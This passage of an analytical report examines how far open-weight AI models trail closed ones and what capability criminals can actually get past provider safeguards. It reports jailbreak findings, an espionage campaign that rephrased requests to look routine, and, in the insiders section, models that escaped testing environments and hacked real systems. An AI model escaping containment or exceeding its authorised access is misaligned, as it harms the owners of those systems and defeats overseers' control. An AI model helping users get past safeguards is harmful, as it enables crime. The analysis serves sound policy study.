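Published estimates of the lag compare how models perform in tests, often with the closed models' outer safeguards switched off. Outer safeguards are the filters and monitoring that a company runs around a model, separate from the refusals it trains into the weights. CAISI tested Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 without outer safeguards in July 2026. Ordinary customers get closed models with those safeguards on, and some closed models may not be available to them at all.

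CAISI tested every model with its trained refusals in place, including the open-weight GLM-5.2, although anyone with GLM-5.2's weights can remove them. This comparison overstates the closed models' advantage for someone planning a crime. On ExploitBench, which tests attacks on Chrome's V8 engine, GPT-5.5 scored 40.7% and GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%. A criminal would get the full benefit of that 19-point lead only if GPT-5.5's filters never blocked their requests.

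### Usable capability

Usable capability is what a particular person can get out of a model for a particular use. For an open-weight model, that is what the model can do with its safeguards removed. For a closed model, it is what the version available to that person can do under the safeguards they can't get around.

Write U for the usable capability of the best closed model. A use was hosted-only if its threshold T lay above O, the level of the best open-weight model, and no higher than C, the level of the best hosted one. For a given outsider, the condition becomes

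O < T ≤ U

The capability a person can get from hosted models (U) can't be higher than that of the frontier (C), and safeguards and restricted release may make it much lower. If U is below the capability of open-weight models (O), that person can't do anything with a hosted model that they couldn't do with an open-weight one, however far ahead C is.

The usable lag is the time from when a closed model becomes good enough for the person's purpose to when an open-weight model does. It is negative if the open-weight model is good enough first.

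Suppose draining a pension fund's accounts requires a model that scores 170. The best closed model reaches 170 on 1 January and the best open-weight model on 1 July, so the measured lag is six months. Both kinds of model improve by 14 points a year. The closed model's filters block some of the thief's requests, so he gets only as much out of it as he would from an unfiltered model with a lower score:

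| Points the thief loses to filters | Closed model is good enough for him | Downloaded model is good enough | Usable lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 January | 1 July | 6 months |
| 3.5 | 1 April | 1 July | 3 months |
| 7 | 1 July | 1 July | None |
| 10.5 | 1 October | 1 July | Minus 3 months |

A capability index would show a six-month lag in all four cases. If the filters reduce the closed model's usefulness to him by 7 points, it is no more useful to him on 1 January than the open-weight model he could download that day. If they reduce it by more than that, he has no reason to use the closed model for this job and leave records with its provider.

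Real filters lower scores more on some tasks than on others. They hardly affect ordinary office work, so for most customers the usable lag is about the same as the measured one. For the thief, the usable lag depends on which steps the filters block. If they block only the exploit, he can build it with a downloaded model and use the closed model to study the fund's payment system and write to its staff. The closed model's provider then has records of the steps that looked harmless, but not of the exploit.

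### Tests with the safeguards on

CAISI also tested the public versions of the closed models, with their safeguards in place. It gave GLM-5.2 ten ExploitBench tasks, each with up to 300 turns, and the model never refused. But when CAISI sent 30 hacking requests that stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, GLM-5.2 refused most of them. An attacker who doesn't state such a purpose may therefore get the model's help without altering its weights. Similarly, in AISI's own tests of open-weight models, DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but this barely slowed the testers.

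According to The Next Web, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks that SaferAI set, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it. Claude therefore has no score on that test, so the gap in usable hacking capability can't be measured in months. For someone who entered the hacking tasks as written, GLM-5.2 was more useful, even though it was a few months behind in ability.

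Attackers can reword the tasks, though. The operators of the 2025 espionage campaign got Claude's help by making their requests look routine. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, AISI has found universal jailbreaks, which get past a model's safeguards on a wide range of harmful requests, in every system it has tested. The safeguards varied widely in how well they held up, and AISI thinks this usually depends on how much effort the company puts in. The Next Web reports that the non-profit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two closed models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

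These failures raise U most for people with the skill and patience to find them, who may get nearly the full ability of a closed model. A beginner who gives up after three refusals might be better off with an open-weight model. This partly reverses the earlier pattern, in which beginners were most likely to need a hosted model.

The usable lag, U, also depends on every other closed model an outsider can access. If Anthropic's filters stop the thief but a rival's equally capable model helps him, his usable lag is still six months, and the rival has the records of what he did. Strict safeguards at one company therefore mostly protect that company. The usable lag would fall to zero only if every company with a model better than the best open-weight one had filters that worked against him.

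A company can fix a jailbreak once it learns of it, so U can fall from one day to the next. O can't fall, because people keep the open-weight models they have already downloaded.

### Models that most people can't use

A company can also lower U by not selling the model. *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) describes how Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview, offering it only for defensive work through a programme called Project Glasswing. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* mentions that American officials allowed a limited return of the Mythos models after earlier restrictions over cybersecurity.

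This makes it harder to say when the clock starts. In October, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had held Mythos back from February to June, and had probably given up much of its lead by doing so, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. GLM-5.3, which built browser exploits about as well as Mythos Preview in Anthropic's tests, became available to download at the end of August:

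| When the clock starts | Time until anyone could download GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|
| February, when Anthropic began holding Mythos back | 6 to 7 months |
| 7 April, when it announced Mythos Preview | Almost 5 months |
| June, when it stopped holding Mythos back | 2 to 3 months |

The count from February is the best guide to how far behind Z.ai was. The count from June is more relevant to tracing an ordinary customer, but it assumes customers could get the same hacking ability from what Anthropic released in June.

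Comparisons with restricted models can mislead in the same way. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, against 78.0% for Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5. Most attackers in August couldn't have used Mythos 5, so its lead of almost 24 points gave them no reason to use a hosted service. They were choosing between GLM-5.3 and the closed models they could get.

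U also differs between customers. The organisations in Project Glasswing could use Mythos Preview, so U was higher for them than for someone who signed up for an ordinary service with a false name. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that OpenAI has made GPT-5.5-Cyber, its model for security work, more permissive and more capable. These changes raise U for anyone with access to the model.

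Vetting customers makes misuse easier to trace. If someone at an approved company builds an illegal exploit, the provider knows which company to contact, though it may need the company's help to identify the employee. Vetting also leaves far fewer people to trace and tends to exclude those most likely to hide their identity.

### The release pause and the withheld findings

In November 2026, Amodei announced a broader restriction in an essay quoted in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). He wrote that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the filters that detect misuse, because the existing ones weren't good enough for more capable models. Anthropic had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring.

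Tech Trenches doubts that Anthropic gave up much by pausing, since Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 had come out three weeks before the essay. A short pause will hardly change what outsiders can use, but if it lasts, open-weight models will gain more than a point a month on Anthropic's best public model, at the pace of 14 points a year. Another company could cancel this out with a single release. Amodei says American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

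*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) also quotes Amodei as thinking that these companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. That range allows for a longer lead than most published estimates do, possibly because he knows about models that nobody outside the companies has tested.

Days later, on 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses weren't an immediate threat to the public. The companies have restricted access to the findings and aren't publishing their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They are also adding safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

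If those safeguards work, no outsider will be able to use a hosted model to find these weaknesses. But the companies point out that American labs aren't the only ones doing research, and an open-weight model may eventually find them anyway. If one does, the attack would go straight from something outsiders couldn't do with AI to something anyone with enough hardware could do privately, without ever being hosted-only.

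Defenders can still use the time before that happens. OpenAI and Anthropic now plan to move their own systems to cryptography without these weaknesses by mid-2027, years earlier than they had intended. But there are no records of outsiders misusing the capability during this period, because they don't have it yet.

### Do blocked users move to open-weight models?

Safeguards may push determined offenders towards open-weight models, which they can download and run outside the provider's filters and records. Provider records may therefore become less useful sooner than the measured lag suggests. Saxe expects criminals to run teams of agents privately, and considers GLM-5.2, rather than the more capable Mythos, "the real security emergency".

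Users blocked by a closed model still leave a trace with its provider. Suppose an extortionist asks a closed model to attack a freight company's payroll server. The filter blocks him, so he downloads an open-weight model that evening and uses it instead. The provider has no record of the attack, but it has the request that names the server and the account that sent it. An investigator who asks for these before the provider deletes its logs can find him almost as easily as if the closed model had helped.

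Safeguards can affect both the amount of crime and how much of it can be traced. Suppose 100 people try to break into companies with a closed model. Without filters, all of them succeed. With filters, 20 get around them, 50 give up, and 30 switch to a downloaded model that is good enough.

| | No filters | Filters |
|---|---|---|
| Break-ins | 100 | 50 |
| Provider has records of the break-in | 100 | 20 |
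| Provider has only a blocked request | 0 | 30 |
| Provider has no record at all | 0 | 0 |

The filters halve the number of break-ins but also reduce the share that the provider can document in full, from 100% to 40%. That may still be worthwhile, since most companies would rather avoid a break-in than have it well documented.

The last row is zero only because everyone tried the closed model first. Once people learn that it refuses, some will skip it, and their blocked requests will disappear too. This has already happened on dark-web forums where offenders warn each other away from cloud services.

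Users blocked by a closed model don't always move to an open-weight one. When filters on Anthropic's stronger models blocked the researcher working on bird flu, the researcher switched to weaker Claude models, so the company's records still covered the activity. Hugging Face did switch to an open-weight model after closed ones refused to help, but it was defending itself. No one has published a count of how many blocked criminals do the same, and providers can't easily produce one, because they can't tell a banned user who has moved to private hardware from one who has given up.

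Blocked requests can expose prohibited users. Anthropic discovered the platform that served military-linked scientists because a filter had blocked one request. After the 2025 espionage campaign, Anthropic said it had developed better classifiers to flag malicious activity. But a stricter filter catches more innocent people. SaferAI's testers must have left a long series of refused hacking requests in their account, and a security company studying an attack on itself would do the same. A blocked request is therefore a reason to look at an account more closely, but it is much weaker evidence than a log of a model carrying out an attack.

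### Insiders, vetted users and thieves

Developers' staff, the outside evaluators working with them and a limited group of approved customers have access to the best closed models with the fewest restrictions. For them, U can be close to C, so the hosted-only set is much larger than it is for the public. Johnson reports that Anthropic has given METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access" to its models.

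This group is small enough to make tracing much easier. If someone had attacked a bank in April 2026 with an exploit that seemed to require Mythos Preview, an investigator could have started with Anthropic's staff and the organisations in Project Glasswing. The attacker might not have been among them, because human experts can build such exploits too. A criminal could also have broken into an approved organisation and used its account, and the records would then have pointed to that organisation at first.

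Tracing an insider depends on whether the developer monitors for misuse and is willing to report what it finds. The same is true when no person intended the attack. Johnson notes that in the summer of 2026, models from several companies escaped internal testing environments and in some cases hacked into real systems while pursuing an objective. The responsible company's logs are likely to hold the best evidence of such a break-in.

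Someone who steals a model's weights avoids all of this. To Thema Online's *Συναγερμός για την ασφάλεια του Διαδικτύου* mentions a Financial Times report on gaps in how OpenAI and Anthropic protect their advanced models from state spies. Anthropic is setting up new computing systems to protect its weights, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. A state that stole a frontier model's weights could run the model on its own servers without filters or a provider's logs, and would have no lag behind the frontier. The developer might have a record of the theft, but it would have no record of how the model was used afterwards.

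## What sets the length of the lag, and where it may go

Someone who steals a frontier model's weights can run it privately straight away. Everyone else has to wait until another developer trains a model of similar ability and publishes its weights. The wait is shorter when open-weight developers can copy the frontier's work cheaply, and longer when they lack computing power or keep their best models closed. The wait also depends on how fast closed developers improve their models.

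### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, makes copying cheaper. *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, a Reuters investigation carried by NDTV, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-72B. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is attractive because developers can get repeated use out of one expensive query.

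Some abilities transfer better than others. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho compares DeepSeek-R1 with smaller Qwen models trained on its answers. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 92.8% on the mathematics problems in MATH, close to R1's 97.3%. It scored 49.1% on the science questions in GPQA Diamond, compared with 71.5% for R1.

Ho tentatively guesses that distillation lets a developer match a stronger model with several times less computing power, but not ten times less. That saving would be smaller than the gap in spending, since in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as Z.ai and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, put together. Distillation also can't replace all of the training, because a model usually still has to learn from its own trial and error to reason well on many kinds of task.

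On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai) of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build models. They alleged that Z.ai had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026. In a summary in Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*, they argued that distillation lets Chinese models keep closing the gap without the usual cost of research and computing.

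China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day that distillation is a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. Chen and Li (2026), writing for the state-run Global Times in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, report that the ministry accused Washington of a double standard and promised to retaliate if the US acted against Chinese companies on these grounds. They also complain that the agencies provided no evidence.

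According to Just Security, a site on law and national security, Anthropic said in February that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had conducted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through over 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September, Anthropic's count was nearly 200 million exchanges. The two counts cover different groups of companies, so they don't show how fast the practice grew.

Nobody seems to have measured how many months distillation takes off the lag. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The blogger thezvi writes in *On Kimi K3* that Moonshot clearly distilled from Claude, but that much of the model's improvement came from making it bigger. Moonshot credits changes to the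 model's architecture.

Distillation might also shorten the measured lag more than the real one. An April 2026 White House memo argued that distilled models seem to match the originals only on selected benchmarks. *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) answers that this is no longer consistently true, citing GLM-5.1's hacking ability as a counterexample.

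The best evidence that distillation matters is that two Chinese labs reportedly slowed down after it got harder. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had predicted in April that the abilities of distilled models might not hold up as detection improved, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In November, Z.ai missed the planned release date of its next flagship, GLM-5.5. A person familiar with the matter partly blamed better safeguards against distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Another said the safeguards had also slowed Moonshot, which had begun distilling from Google's and Meta's models instead. One late release and two anonymous accounts suggest an effect on the lag but don't show how large it is.

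Companies that distil hide their identity much as other banned users do. The US agencies describe fake accounts and grey-market resellers that defeat tracing. If providers close these routes, open-weight models may fall further behind, and people who misuse hosted models will also find it harder to hide.

### Computing power

Since 19 November 2026, overseas data centres have needed a US licence to rent Chinese companies advanced American computing power above a level roughly equal to 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Until then, Chinese developers could use Nvidia's best chips abroad without importing them. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that some operators already providing such services have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, and that officials will decide case by case.

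Moonshot is especially exposed because it rents the computers it trains on and prefers overseas providers. A person with knowledge of its operations told Reuters that the company normally leaves about six months between major releases and expects the gap to grow to a year or more if it loses overseas access entirely. In that case, Kimi K4 might not arrive until around mid-2027.

A delay like that adds directly to the lag. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the closed frontier when Moonshot published it on 4 November, by Raschka's measure. If Kimi K4 came out on 1 July 2027 and nobody published a better open-weight model before then, the lag would reach about ten months. Other developers will probably publish something before then, and Moonshot may too, since it released K3.1 Pro less than four months after K3.

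Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told VOA that such intermediate models depend less on the chip rule because developers make them mostly by post-training, which refines a model they already have. Limits on distillation therefore affect these releases first. Flagships need pretraining, the long initial run that builds a model's basic abilities, and a chip shortage does the most damage at that stage.

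Chinese developers have coped with much less computing power before. Epoch AI lists 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations for training Kimi K2.5 and a speculative 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5, more than eleven times as many. Kimi K2.5 came out just under six months after GPT-5 and scored within two points of it on the ECI. A developer that follows can use methods that need less computing power and knows in advance what works. So far, having less computing power has delayed Chinese developers, and a bigger shortage would probably delay them further.

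How long a shortage lasts depends on Chinese chips. Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on systems that use its processors. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge, calls 2027 a critical year for finding out whether such systems can sustain long training runs.

### What developers choose to publish

The lag depends only on the best open-weight model anyone has published, so most companies' decisions don't affect it. Alibaba kept Qwen 3.6 Plus closed in spring 2026, but Z.ai published a slightly better model a week later. Z.ai waited two weeks before publishing GLM-5.3's weights, which added at most two weeks to the lag.

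Meta's change of policy mattered far more. In July 2024, Mark Zuckerberg argued that open models were "the path forward", and Meta's Llama 3.1 led open-weight models at the time. On 8 April 2026, Meta released Muse Spark as a closed model. Muse Spark scored 155.1 in Epoch AI's May data, while GLM-5.1, the best open-weight model on the day of Muse Spark's release, scored 149.9. GLM-5.1 was eight months behind that day under Epoch AI's stricter rule, because GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored less than a tenth of a point higher. Gemini 3 Pro, the first closed model clearly ahead of GLM-5.1, was less than five months old. If Meta had published Muse Spark's weights, the lag that day would have been two months.

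Companies change their minds about open weights in both directions. Baidu dropped its commitment to closed models after DeepSeek-R1's success, and Meta has said it will eventually offer open versions of its new models. Amazon published the weights of Ergo on 1 December 2026. Ergo was 175 days behind the frontier at release and weaker than Kimi K3.1 Pro, so it didn't shorten the lag. But Amazon is an American company, and the chip rule is aimed at Chinese ones. If Chinese releases slow down or stop, models like Ergo will determine the lag.

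### When the frontier slows down

A delay at a closed developer can shorten the lag even if open-weight developers don't speed up. Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next model is an example, though the effect takes time to appear.

Suppose a delay moves the date when the new model scores 180 from 1 June 2027 to 13 July, and an open-weight model reaches 180 on 1 January 2028 either way. The lag at that level is then just over five and a half months instead of seven. The score gap narrows as soon as the new model misses its original date, by about 1.6 points at the recent pace of 14 points a year. The lag in months doesn't change until open-weight models reach the level that Anthropic reached late.

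That assumes Anthropic would have reached 180 first. If OpenAI gets there in June anyway, the delay doesn't affect the lag. It also assumes that open-weight developers weren't planning to distil from the delayed model. If they were, they may be late as well.

Closed developers may also pull further ahead by using AI in their own research. Ho points out they can run more of the best models for this than their rivals. In April 2026, he thought the benefit was modest but expected it to grow within a few years.

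### Estimates since 2024

Epoch AI's estimate of the lag fell from about a year, as TIME reported in November 2024, to 3.5 months in October 2025. Much of that drop probably came from a change of method, since the later figure is an average going back to January 2023 and so overlaps with the period the earlier one covered. The four-month estimate for early 2026 came from a third calculation, so the three figures don't form a trend.

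Epoch AI also estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. That figure compares countries, so it leaves out Llama, an American model that was for a time the best open-weight model.

Estimates of the lag differed widely within weeks of Kimi K3's announcement in July 2026. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that it had shrunk from 6–8 months to "something approaching a matter of weeks", according to *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026). thezvi put it at four months or more, with a median guess of six. Raschka later calculated a lag of 95 days.

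*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that the lag is shrinking. The researchers divided the history of language models into three eras and measured how long open models took to match the first closed model of each. This took 8.5 months in the reasoning era, which began with o1-preview in September 2024, and 4.8 months in the agent era, which they start with Claude Opus 4.5. They conclude that the time has halved with each era.

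That halving depends on debatable choices. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on their own tests, and open models took six months to match it. The lag in the reasoning era is even less certain. On several of the benchmarks in *How far behind are open models*, DeepSeek-R1 reached o1-preview's level after only 4.3 months. With that figure, the lag hardly changed between the two eras.

A trend is easier to judge from estimates that use one method throughout:

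| Series | Results | Direction since early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, lag at release | Llama 3.1: 71 days; DeepSeek-R1: 130; Kimi K3: 95; Kimi K3.1 Pro: 64 | Down |
| Cloutier and colleagues, time to match an era's first model | 8.5 months, then 4.8 or 6 | Down |
| ECI since DeepSeek-R1, as reported by the newsletter Interconnects | Roughly 3 to 7 months | None |
| *How far behind are open models*, 17 benchmarks | Smallest around January 2025 | Up |

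These series differ on whether the lag is growing or shrinking, so they don't establish a trend. In Raschka's series, the lag shrinks only if the series starts with R1, since Llama 3.1 was nearly as close to the frontier in 2024 as Kimi K3.1 Pro was in November 2026. The lag across the 17 benchmarks grew in both the public and the private tests, which makes the increase less likely to be an accident, but that study ended before Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 came out.

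### A forecast for 3 December 2026

In mid-2026, Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, plotted the lag on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026). The lag had been shrinking since about summer 2024. Dborin extended the line of best fit, which reached zero around 3 December 2026.

On 3 December, Raschka found that the best open-weight model was 93 days behind. Because the evaluations in the Intelligence Index change between versions, he used a different index from the same company, so this isn't an exact test. But the closed leader scored 368 and the open-weight leader 337, and a change of index seems unlikely to eliminate that gap.

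Dborin hadn't believed the forecast either. When he repeated the analysis on 18 separate benchmarks, the average lag was almost flat at just under five months. Much of the improvement had come from coding, where open-weight models had gone from 15 months behind to one or two. On most of the other benchmarks, the lag had grown a little. Once coding had almost caught up, it couldn't reduce the average much further, but a straight-line forecast depends on the same improvement continuing.

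Catching up also takes a minimum amount of time. Ho notes that even a developer who understood a new closed model's methods on the day of its release would have to train a model, which might take three months. Copying and distillation can bring the lag down towards that minimum. To reach zero, an open-weight developer would have to make the next advance first, or at the same time as the closed developers. Nothing in the earlier trend showed that any open-weight developer was about to do this.

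### If the lag closes

Cloutier and colleagues make the best case that the lag will keep shrinking. They argue that when a closed developer makes an advance, others eventually work out how it did so. If the time others take to catch up halves again, the first model of the next era will keep its lead for two to three months. Fedasiuk thinks the gap is already down to weeks. But Cloutier and colleagues still prefer Claude Fable 5 for their own work, even though Kimi K3 scored higher on their tests, so a lag that closes on benchmarks may remain in practice.

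If the lag were one month, then about three-quarters of the time, none of the five invented uses in the earlier example would be hosted-only. Providers would then have records only when people chose hosted services for convenience, and many of those services would be running open-weight models. One such host, Fireworks AI, already processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March. Companies like Fireworks would hold some of the records that frontier developers hold now.

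### If it holds

Ho thinks the lag has stayed roughly constant because the gap in computing power has also stayed roughly constant. Copying also tends to keep the lag steady, because the further behind a developer is, the more it can learn from published work and stronger models. Kimi K3 fits this pattern, despite the excitement about it. As thezvi points out, its preliminary ECI score was exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models.

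The hosted-only set would then keep moving up and, if closed models kept improving at the same pace, stay about the same size.

### If it widens

Chan expects the gap between Chinese and American models to widen in the near term. Tang Jie, who runs Z.ai, said it might already be widening, even though his company has an interest in seeming close to the frontier. Ho thought in April that the gap was unlikely to narrow much for two or three years, because American companies were building data centres on a scale that Chinese companies couldn't match under export controls.

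This outcome has the most direct evidence for 2027 of the three. Z.ai's flagship is already late, and Moonshot expects its next one to be late too. But both companies released strong models in November, and Moonshot has been looking for computing power in Europe. American developers also limit how far the lag can grow. If Ergo is typical of what they publish, the lag would settle at around six months at release even without the Chinese models.

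The hosted-only set would then grow, but only with uses that no downloaded model can handle yet.

### If governments limit open releases

Governments could also forbid developers to publish weights above some level of capability. If every country with a strong developer set the limit at 165 on the ECI, uses with lower thresholds would still leave the hosted-only set as open models caught up, but uses with higher thresholds would stay in it while the ban held. The set would therefore grow with each advance in closed models.

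A ban in one country would do much less. If the United States forbade its companies to publish strong models, Ergo's successors would stay closed, but the best open-weight models would still come from China. If only China imposed a ban, the lag would grow no further than that of the best American open-weight model. An agreement between the two looks distant because China is threatening countermeasures over distillation alone.

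The United States could instead ban Chinese open-weight models. Nearly 200 American startups have urged the government not to do this, arguing that losing access would make them less competitive. Those startups would have to obey a ban, but a criminal who already had a copy could ignore it.

Developers can also set narrower limits themselves, as Moonshot did when it reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability. Any limit gets harder to maintain over time because, as Toner points out, reaching a fixed level of capability costs less every year. A ban at 165 might bind only a few large companies at first. Several years later, a university laboratory or a small company in a country outside the agreement might be able to train and publish a model that good.
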